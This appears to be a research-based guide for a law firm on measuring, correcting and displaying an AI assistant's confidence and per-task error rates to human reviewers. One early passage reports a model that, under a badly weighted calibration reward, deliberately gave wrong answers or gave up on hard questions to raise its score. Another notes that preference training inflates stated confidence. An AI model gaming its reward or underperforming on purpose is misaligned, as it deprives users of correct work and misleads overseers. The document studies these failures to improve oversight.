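Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding right answers. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model loses nothing by stating 100% confidence every time. Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it depended on the stated confidence as well:

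$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The second term is the penalty from the Brier score.

Suppose the assistant is working on a risk assessment that it has a 70% chance of getting right. Its average reward depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
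|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Honest reporting earns the most. This holds for any chance $p$ of being right, because the average reward works out as

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right and lowers the reward otherwise. The remaining term, $p^2$, increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

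If the penalty is too large relative to the reward for being right, the model can score better by giving wrong answers on purpose. Without any reward for being right, an answer with a 70% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70% would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. They also tried restoring the reward and doubling the penalty. An answer with probability $p$ of being right, and an honestly stated confidence, then earns $p(2p - 1)$ on average. This is negative when $p$ is below half, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hard ones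 and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. With the original penalty, accuracy hardly changed.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the new reward cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63% to 62%. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered ECE only to 0.34. On kinds of question that weren't in its training data, the new model's ECE was 0.21, which was lower than the ordinary model's 0.46 but still too high for reviewers to take its confidence scores at face value.

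Researchers are still developing the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. A law firm can't usually retrain a commercial model, but it can ask the supplier whether training rewarded accurate confidence and then check the result on its own contracts.

### Choosing a signal

The signals differ widely in what they cost and need. The figures below are in multiples of the cost of one plain answer.

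| Signal | Approximate cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | A supplier that releases them |
| Stated confidence | 1 | A line in the prompt |
| P(True) | 2 | Token probabilities, or several repeats of the question |
| Agreement among samples | 6 to 11 | A way to group answers by meaning |
| Separate checker | 2, if it is as large as the assistant | Thousands of marked answers, or an existing model |
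| Training for accurate confidence | 1 to 3 | Control over the model's training |

(The range in the last row reflects extra text. Damani and colleagues' model wrote about 2.7 times as much when it analysed its uncertainty. Without the analysis it wrote only slightly more than the ordinary model, and its ECE was 0.09.)

The firm could start with stated confidence on its audited outputs and calculate the AUROC for each task type. If stated confidence ranks risk assessments poorly, the firm could try ten samples for each risk assessment. That would mean 2,000 extra answers a week, compared with 10,000 if it did this for every task type.

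### Why one correction doesn't fit every task

Once the firm has graded some answers, it can correct a miscalibrated confidence signal without changing the assistant. The simplest way is to group the graded answers by stated confidence and replace each stated figure with the share of that group that were right. If answers labelled "95%" are right 80% of the time, reviewers see "80%" instead.

This goes wrong when the firm pools its task types. Suppose the assistant marks 500 outputs "95%" and the firm checks them all:

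| Task type | Marked "95%" | Right | Share right | Pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date extractions | 300 | 297 | 99% | 93% |
| Clause summaries | 100 | 93 | 93% | 93% |
| Risk assessments | 100 | 75 | 75% | 93% |
| All | 500 | 465 | 93% | 93% |

After the correction, the signal is perfectly calibrated for the 500 outputs as a whole, but it is 18 points too high on risk assessments and 6 points too low on dates. The correction made the signal less accurate for dates, where the original 95% was only 4 points too low.

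The firm should therefore correct confidence scores separately for each task type, so that "95%" becomes 99% on a date and 75% on a risk assessment. This requires enough checked answers at each confidence level within each type. With 50 checked dates, the firm couldn't tell 99% accuracy from 95%. Where it has too few answers, it can use fewer, broader confidence levels, or give every output the average accuracy for its task type until it has checked more.

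### Multicalibration

Accuracy depends on other features besides task type, and these features can overlap. For example, a risk assessment can concern a contract that is governed by foreign law and poorly scanned. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, so correcting the signal separately for each combination soon leaves too few cases in each. But the same features make only 20 groups, such as "foreign law" or "scanned", and each group may contain plenty of cases. A signal is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap.

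Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe an algorithm for this:

1. For every group and every confidence level, compare the confidence $v$ with the share of answers that were right, $u$.
2. Multiply $(v - u)^2$ by the share of all answers that fall in that group at that level. This is the value of correcting it.
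3. Find the correction with the highest value and change $v$ to $u$ for those answers only.
4. Repeat until the values within each group add up to less than a chosen threshold.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the marked answers by exactly its value, so the algorithm cannot go round in circles.

Take the firm's 200 audited risk assessments again, and suppose that all of them had a confidence of 70%. Sorted by file quality as well as governing law, the results are:

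| | Clean file | Scan | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | 91 of 110 right (83%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 112 of 140 (80%) |
| Foreign law | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| All | 109 of 140 (78%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The list has four groups: domestic law, foreign law, clean files and scans. Correcting foreign law initially has the highest value, (60/200) × (0.70 − 0.47)², or about 0.016, followed by scans at 0.010. The algorithm therefore first lowers all 60 foreign-law assessments to 47%.

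It then recalculates. The only clean files still at 70% are the 110 under domestic law, and 83% of those were right. Correcting them is worth about 0.009, more than any other correction, so it raises them to 83%. The 30 domestic scans stay at 70%, which already matches the share that were right.

With a threshold of 0.003, the algorithm stops there, leaving foreign-law scans and foreign-law clean files in one group at 47%, although 33% of the scans and 60% of the clean files were right. A lower threshold would separate them, but with only 30 cases of each, part of that difference could be chance. Because the algorithm finds splits by searching through results, the firm should test the corrected signal on fresh outputs.

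Fedorova and colleagues applied the algorithm to answers from an open model, Qwen3-8B, on four sets of factual and academic questions. They grouped answers by topic and by features of the model's written reasoning, which another model labelled. Confidence corrected by topic could match accuracy on average and still be wrong for answers reached by a particular kind of reasoning. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, average confidence was 76% and 75% were right. Of those whose reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest.

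On the hardest academic set, the uncorrected signal had a Brier score of 0.36. The score fell to 0.18 with a single correction for all answers, to 0.16 with correction by topic, and to 0.14 with the reasoning groups added. Most of the gain came from the single correction, but it doesn't ensure that the signal is right on any particular topic. Across the four sets, the reasoning groups reduced the score by a further 5% to 15%.

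To use them, the firm would need a model whose reasoning it can read. It would also need marked answers from its own work, because Fedorova and colleagues' corrections worked best on the question set they came from.

### Errors that leave no trace in the signal

Some wrong answers get confidence signals as high as those for right answers. Suppose an amendment moved a contract's end date, but nobody put the amendment in the file. The assistant reads the original date correctly, gives it every time, and replies "True" when asked to confirm it, so every signal will be high even though the date is wrong.

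Errors can be just as stable when the model has all the information. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of the wrong answers that models had given with a probability of at least 95% persisted when the researchers sampled ten more answers. In two models, agreement among samples separated these errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of only 0.52 and 0.54. A measure taken from the model's final layer reached 0.69 and 0.73, so the model's internal state held some information that repeated answers did not reveal. The firm could use this measure only with a model whose internals it can access. A model can also be highly certain of a wrong answer when it is capable of producing the right one, as in the cases that *HACK* (2025) studies.

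*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that as models admit more often that they don't know, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which signals based on the output are least able to detect. A model update might therefore lower a firm's error rate while making its confidence signal less useful.

Correcting by group helps only partly. If confident errors are common in foreign-law contracts, multicalibration will lower the confidence of all answers about those contracts, and the reviewer will know to check them more closely. But she can't tell from the lower confidence which answers are wrong unless some other feature separates them from the correct ones.

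Training can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers. Michael and colleagues warn that if people prefer confident answers, this training may teach a model to express more confidence than it should. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B trained on preferences between answers was much worse calibrated than the base model or a version trained only on example answers.

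The firm can correct inflated confidence if answers with higher confidence are still more likely to be right. If answers given 95% confidence are right 75% of the time, and those given 85% are right 60% of the time, the firm can relabel them 75% and 60%. But if training has pushed nearly every answer to the top of the scale, as with GPT-5.6-sol in Sánchez's test, relabelling gives a reviewer little more than the average error rate. She can't tell from the number which of these has happened, so the firm has to compare confidence with graded answers after every update.

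## Showing the track record for each task type

Once the firm has measured the assistant's error rate on each type of task, it can show reviewers that rate and the number of outputs the auditors checked. Without this track record, reviewers judge the assistant's accuracy from what they have heard about it, how it did on other work, and the errors they happen to notice.

### What reviewers believe without a record

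In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested what happens to these beliefs when one assistant does several kinds of work. Their 240 participants each did ten rounds of each of three tasks: finding grammar errors in sentences, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant would be right next time.

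Participants' beliefs about the assistant partly carried over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. The lower figure comes from a model that accounts for some people being consistently more optimistic than others, so the higher one may partly reflect that optimism. Once the researchers accounted for what participants believed, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task made no difference to their beliefs at the start of the next.

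Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who finds an assistant good at one task has some reason to expect it to do well at another, since better models tend to be better at most things. But in this experiment, as at the law firm, accuracy on one task was a poor guide to accuracy on another.

Within a task, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers judged this by Bayes' rule, which determines how much each new result should change a belief. They treated a person's starting belief as if it rested on $n_0$ earlier results. If her belief so far is $m$, result number $t$ should change it by

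$$\frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. To estimate $n_0$, the researchers asked participants beforehand how one right or one wrong answer would change their belief. The actual changes were 0.47 to 0.52 times the size that Bayes' rule required, depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent replies.

Suppose a reviewer at the law firm has spent the morning checking dates, nearly all of which were right, and now turns to risk assessments. She expects 90% of those to be right, as firmly as if she had already seen ten of them. She then checks 20 risk assessments, and 14 are right. By Bayes' rule, she should now expect (9 + 14) / (10 + 20), or 77%, to be right. If she lowers her estimate by only half that much, she will still expect 83%, when the true figure is 70%. Even this assumes that she learns the correct answer every time, as the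 participants did, whereas a reviewer who accepts a wrong risk assessment may never find out.

The more accurate participants thought the assistant was, the more often they let it answer, though those confident in their own ability did so less. Before participants saw any results, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial belief about 8 points higher. Two reviewers at the firm could therefore begin the same work with different expectations, and a track record would at least give them the same figure to start from.

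People can respond weakly to errors even when they see the error rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex. Participants saw a summary that included the error rate, then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. A successful diagram earned 50 cents.

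The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, each use would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, respectively. So the bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and some may have disliked the risk.

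The researchers expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An exploratory analysis found one exception. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones.

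Anthis and colleagues suggest that an error pattern's alignment and clarity both matter. Alignment is whether the pattern matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user is about where the tool works and fails. Errors on simple diagrams went against expectations, but they were about as easy to notice as errors on complex ones, which might explain why bids hardly differed. The researchers expect people to use a tool less if they can't make out its error pattern at all, but they haven't tested this, or what happens when people are simply told the pattern.

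Some patterns in AI errors on legal work are unexpected and hard to see. In Onit's test of contract extraction, one model was nearly perfect on the names of the parties but poor on the annual contract value. A reviewer who thinks of both tasks as copying from the page would have little reason to expect that difference. A track record for each task would let her learn about it without first catching the errors herself.

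She would also find it hard to infer the assistant's error rate from the answers she had seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they didn't. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would revise their estimates. The average predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One wrong date may therefore affect a reviewer's view of the assistant's other work more than one right date does.

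When people did generalise, they were sometimes badly wrong. After seeing Llama-2-70B correctly track the players' positions in a soccer match, they became more confident that it could answer a very similar question, which it got wrong. The researchers also simulated cautious users who would use a model only for questions they were at least 99% sure it would get right. GPT-4 came last of eight models for these users, though very narrowly (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model), and first when users needed to be only 50% sure. All eight models are long out of date, but people's habits of generalising have probably changed less.

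In this study, most single answers didn't affect beliefs about other questions, but in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, beliefs did carry over between tasks. One explanation is that a single answer changes little, while ten answers from the same assistant create a general impression of it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that fit this explanation, in which people saw an AI agent as a unified intelligence even when the evidence suggested otherwise.

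A reviewer's first impression of an assistant may come from how the firm introduces it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models to make an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, they read a web page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people who were told it was a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those told it was a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

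The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, not on how it was described. But participants who produced better work didn't raise their opinion of the model any more than the others did. Opinions rose when the model met or exceeded expectations. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only modestly with people's grades, which would make any link between quality and opinion harder to detect.

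In the acronym task, people who had read the flattering description also submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as people who had read the unflattering one. This is a reason for the law firm not to launch its assistant with the supplier's marketing, although it isn't over-reliance, because funny acronyms have no right answer.

### Whether a stated error rate changes reliance

Several experiments have tested whether people behave differently when they know how accurate an AI is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people read five transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess for each transcript, and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and about half the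 participants learned how many.

Participants who knew that the AI had got only one or two answers right relied on it less than those who didn't know. When it had got three right, knowing this made no difference, which Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute to people already expecting about that level of accuracy. Knowing the AI's accuracy mattered most when the AI was at its worst. People who didn't know it ended up with fewer right answers than they had given on their own, while people who knew it avoided the drop.

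If the law firm's reviewers expect the AI to be right about 90% of the time on every task, showing them its track record should change their behaviour most on risk assessments and hardly at all on clause summaries. But the game-show experiment was a favourable test, because the accuracy figure described the same five answers that participants were judging. A firm's figure comes from past work, and reviewers may doubt that it applies to the contract in front of them.

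Other experiments have had mixed results on whether stated accuracy matters. Cau and Spano (2025) review four of them in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. In three, people trusted the AI more when its stated accuracy was higher. Two of these, by Yin and colleagues and by Rechkemmer and Yin, involved predicting the outcome of speed dates, and the third, by Kahr and colleagues, involved estimating prison sentences. In the fourth experiment, on loan decisions, He and colleagues found that stated accuracy had no significant effect on reliance.

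Yin and colleagues also found that the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and could change how much the stated accuracy affected it. This is a problem for any track record, because a reviewer's own experience will often differ from it by chance. If the AI gets 30% of risk assessments wrong, there is about a one in six chance that the first five a reviewer sees will all be right. She may then decide that the record is out of date. The firm could warn reviewers that short runs like this are common.

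Cau and Spano also ran their own experiment, in which 288 people decided on loan applications. Participants considered information about the AI less important than the loan details or the explanations. The study grouped the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy together as information about the AI, so the result doesn't show how people valued the accuracy figure by itself. It suggests, though, that some reviewers will pay little attention to a line about past errors.

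*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) comes closest to testing what the law firm needs. Its 225 participants sorted fake reviews from real ones, classified satellite images or identified birds. A third worked alone. Another third had help from an AI and knew that it was 90% accurate overall. The rest had the same help and overall figure, plus a note on 10 of the 30 items. Those 10 items came from two groups on which the AI did much worse than average, and each note gave the AI's accuracy on that item's group.

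The notes could improve final decisions in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's errors on items with a note, and they tended to rely on the AI more for items without one. The firm would want both effects, since a warning on risk assessments could also let reviewers check fewer dates. But the notes didn't always help, because the benefit depended on how obvious the AI's errors already were and on whether people could find the right answer once they knew the AI was likely to be wrong. Each combination of task and condition also had only 25 people, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

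The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. A firm that judged such notes only by questionnaire might therefore drop a design that was working.

### Teaching reviewers where the system fails

The firm could also teach reviewers about the assistant's weak spots before they start work. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. An algorithm searched for kinds of case in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each kind in words. They tested this with AI models of the time, and note that Cabrera and colleagues' experiments used a simulated AI.

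Each lesson began with an example. The participant answered it and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then read a description of that kind of case, the accuracy of the AI and of people on such cases, and advice to use or ignore the AI.

In one task, participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. Those who took the lessons got 82.6% right, compared with 77.2% for those who used the AI without lessons. In the other task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5. The lessons made no difference there, with 74.4% right among those who took them and 75.0% among those who didn't.

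People and the AI each got about 79% of the photographs right alone, so a person who knew when to ignore the AI could often do better. On the exam questions, people got only 53% right alone and the AI got 73%. Knowing that the AI was weak on a subject wouldn't have given them the right answer. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this gap as one reason for the result. Another is that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed uncertainty, so people already had some warning.

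The same could happen with risk assessments. The assistant gets 30% of them wrong, but a junior reviewer who would get 40% wrong on her own may make the work worse by replacing its ratings with hers. The firm should tell her to pass doubtful assessments to a senior lawyer.

Some participants had no lessons but saw the description and the advice beside each case. On the photographs, they did not do significantly better than the untaught group. On the exam questions, they scored about 5 points lower and took 6 seconds longer per question, though the drop in accuracy was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

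Everyone in the study, including the people who got no lessons, first read a card giving the AI's overall accuracy, its accuracy in several categories, and the accuracy of people working alone. Because everyone read the card, the study can't show whether it helped.

The card for the photographs also had a flaw that the firm should avoid, because some of its categories depended on the answer participants were trying to find. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. Participants had to decide whether there was a traffic light before they could tell which figure applied. The figure for daytime or overcast weather was more useful because they could see the weather.

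### Writing the display line

The firm can show errors as a count, such as "60 of 200 wrong", or as a percentage. Percentages let reviewers compare task types even when the samples differ in size, and counts show them how much evidence there is. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave participants both, which seems sensible, but none of the experiments described here compared the two formats.

The lines should all show the percentage wrong, or all show the percentage right. The percentage wrong is probably better, because reviewers may notice the difference between 2% and 30% wrong more readily than the difference between 98% and 70% right. The firm would have to test this too.

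The rate should describe the narrowest group of cases that the reviewer can recognise and the auditors have checked often enough. For a contract under foreign law, the reviewer should see the audit's figure of 32 wrong out of 60 instead of 60 out of 200. The assistant's overall error rate should not be shown beside a risk assessment.

Showing how accurately people do the same work, as Mozannar and colleagues' card does, could help a reviewer decide whether to override the assistant. If the firm's own lawyers get 15% of risk assessments wrong, it is worth having them review the assistant's assessments. The comparison is fair only if the lawyers and the assistant assessed the same contracts and the auditor judged both by the same standard.

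The line should also include the sample size and date, because "2% wrong" alone suggests more certainty than a sample of only 50 supports. When the supplier replaces the model, the firm should change the line to "Not yet measured on the current version" until it has checked output from the new model. The firm can keep the old result as background if it is clearly labeled.

Biswas and colleagues suggest telling users how much evidence they have seen, as in "so far based on 3 examples", or showing a running tally, such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session", but they tested neither. A tally from a single session is weak evidence because eight right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%, and the reviewer may have verified only the answers that looked doubtful.

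Cabrera and colleagues drew three principles for such notes from earlier research. A note should help people decide whether to override the AI and how, it should be short and simple, and it should appear only for errors that are common or serious. To help with the "how", the firm's auditor can record what the errors have in common. Suppose that 45 of the 60 wrong risk assessments rated the risk too low. The lines could then read:

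| Task type | Display line |
|---|---|
| Date extractions | We checked 50 dates from September to November 2026 and found 1 wrong (2%). With so few checked, the true rate could be as high as 10%. |
| Clause summaries | We checked 100 summaries from September to November 2026 and found 10 wrong (10%). The true rate is probably between 5% and 17%. |
| Risk assessments | We checked 200 assessments from September to November 2026 and found 60 wrong (30%). Of these, 45 rated the risk too low, and 12 would have changed our advice. |

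The third line omits its range, which is narrower relative to the rate than the ranges in the other lines, to make room for details that a reviewer can act on. After reading it, she knows to look first for risks that the assistant missed.

### Before the output or beside it

The firm can show the record before reviewers start, each time they switch to another task type, or beside every output. Researchers have tested some of these designs and only proposed others:

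| Design | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy for weak groups, beside the output | Tested by Cabrera and colleagues; helped in some cases |
| One accuracy figure for the AI, shown with its answers | Tested by Bhattacharya and colleagues; reduced reliance on weak AIs. Mixed results in the studies that Cau and Spano review |
| Lessons before the work starts | Tested by Mozannar and colleagues; helped on one task of two |
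| Advice to use or ignore the AI, beside each case | Tested by Mozannar and colleagues; no clear benefit |
| A card with accuracy by category, before the work starts | Used by Mozannar and colleagues, but its own effect is unknown |
| A running tally for the session | Proposed by Biswas and colleagues |
| An explicit description of the error pattern | Proposed by Anthis and colleagues for generative tools |

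None of these studies compared showing the same track record in different places. Biswas and colleagues' results are a reason to show it when a reviewer switches task type, because she then carries over expectations from the previous task. It would help to group the work so that she switches less often, for example by giving her a batch of dates and then a batch of risk assessments.

If a line beside every output shows the track record, the reviewer doesn't need to remember it. But people who see a message constantly may begin to ignore it, so Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting notes to the cases that matter most. If the firm put a line beside every output, reviewers would see 1,000 a week, half of them about dates that are nearly always right.

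The firm could instead show all three lines at the start of each batch and repeat only the one for risk assessments beside the output. That would cut the repeated lines to 200 a week. Reviewers would probably rely more on the outputs without a line, as Cabrera and colleagues' participants did. That extra reliance is useful for dates, once the firm has checked enough of them to be sure that errors are rare. It would be dangerous for a new task type whose error rate nobody has measured, so those outputs need the line "Not yet measured".

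## Showing confidence in a single answer

Besides the track record, the firm can show a reviewer the assistant's confidence in the answer she is reviewing. This can be a number, a level such as "low", a hedge in the text or a highlighted passage. It helps only if the signal separates right answers from wrong ones and she can do something useful about a doubtful answer.

### What readers infer when nothing is shown

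People judge how confident an answer is even when it carries no signal of confidence, and length is one of the things they go by. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers of ordinary AI explanations were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a further experiment, they had models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. Each of 179 people read one version for each of 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model's answer was right.

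Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models are old, but the finding is about readers, so a law firm should expect a two-page risk assessment to seem more reliable than a two-line one.

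Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on answers with no confidence wording even more than on answers that express strong certainty. If the firm adds a confidence signal to some risk assessments but not others, reviewers may therefore treat the unmarked ones as safe to rely on.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

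The three levels of certainty in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", often with more hedging later in the explanation. Readers' confidence rose clearly with each step, even though the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. The wording therefore carried no information about which answers were right.

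The researchers then estimated the effect of wording that reflects the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

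This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was consistently matched. People who did might learn to pay attention to the wording and respond to it more strongly, or they might stop noticing it after a few hundred answers.

Better judgments about the model did not help people answer more accurately. In the multiple-choice part of the experiment, people also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording let people recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough about the subjects to replace them with better ones.

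Experts can run into the same problem if they and the AI find the same cases hard. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people accept high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A law firm's reviewers can at least read the contract or pass a doubtful assessment to a senior lawyer.

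### When the stated confidence is too high

Two online experiments, with 126 people each, tested the effect of inflating an AI's stated confidence. Participants had to work out whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, and on their own they were right about 65% of the time. They made a first guess, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

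In the first experiment, participants didn't learn which answers were right. People whose AI was overconfident by ten points switched to its wrong answers in 41% of cases, compared with 28% for those whose AI was well calibrated. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

The second experiment added a remedy. Participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and what that meant, then practised on ten photographs and learned the right answer after each. Now 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and they switched to its wrong answers in only 32% of cases.

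But they also switched to fewer of the AI's right answers, 20% instead of 27%. (They had already chosen many of the rest themselves.) Their accuracy rose by 8 points from first guess to final answer, which was not a significant improvement on the first experiment. Informed participants with a well-calibrated AI gained 12.5 points. The warning about inflated confidence also led people to trust the AI's answers less, although those were as accurate as before.

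A note such as "this assistant tends to be overconfident" is a poor substitute for correcting the confidence figures, because reviewers then have to adjust them in their heads.

Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, however, describes experiments in which people made better decisions when researchers deliberately exaggerated an AI's confidence. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight, because the exaggeration brings them closer to giving it the weight it deserves. But this depends on the advice being good, and a firm that did it would be giving its own lawyers figures it knows to be false. Exaggerating confidence in risk assessments would also make reviewers more likely to accept the 30% that are wrong.

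A displayed confidence figure can also affect how sure reviewers are of their own decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. So a reviewer who feels sure about an assessment marked "95%" may feel that way partly because of the figure.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found that a few wrong answers with inaccurate confidence reduced people's trust and performance, and that recovery was very slow. This is a reason to test a confidence signal on past work before any reviewer sees it.

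### When confidence points the wrong way

The photograph experiments varied average confidence, so they mainly tested calibration. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues looked at confidence in individual answers. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw an AI's answer, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to get half the puzzles right, which was still much better than the 26% that people got right alone in a pilot.

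On eight puzzles, the confidence matched the answer, meaning the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven it didn't match, because the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The other five were marked medium. People's accuracy rose by 20 points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones. The labels may have been more misleading than that small gain suggests, because most people's first answers were wrong, which left few right answers that bad advice could change.

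Fregosi and colleagues call the two groups "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Suppose the assistant marks 100 risk assessments "90%" and 90 of them are right. The 90% figure is then perfectly calibrated, yet Fregosi and colleagues' method would count the 90 right assessments as calibrated and the ten wrong ones as miscalibrated. Changing the figure could not fix those ten, because any other figure would be wrong for the 100 assessments as a whole.

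Their sorting comes closer to testing discrimination. When confidence matched correctness, every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one (an AUROC of 1), and when it didn't, the order was exactly reversed (an AUROC of 0). The results therefore show how people do with a perfect ranking and with a backward one. Any real signal produces some cases of each kind, and the firm can increase the share of good cases only by finding a signal that ranks answers better.

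Across the 15 answers marked high or low, the label pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven times, so it was almost useless overall. People followed it anyway. They were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with high confidence, and to reject right advice when it came with low confidence. (Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference between the groups could come from the puzzles themselves.)

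Participants also rated the advice's usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with fitting confidence averaged 2.21 and advice with misleading confidence 2.09. A firm that picked the display reviewers found most useful might well end up with the one that expressed the most confidence.

Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of using a weak signal to decide where an AI's messages should hedge. In their task, a person tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place but can't see what it does. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked whether the AI had chosen the intended piece and how they would respond. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements, and their AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

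In another version, each message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt whenever the placement was wrong. Participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of right ones. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to hedge, which no working system can do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55 (0.5 is chance), participants deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

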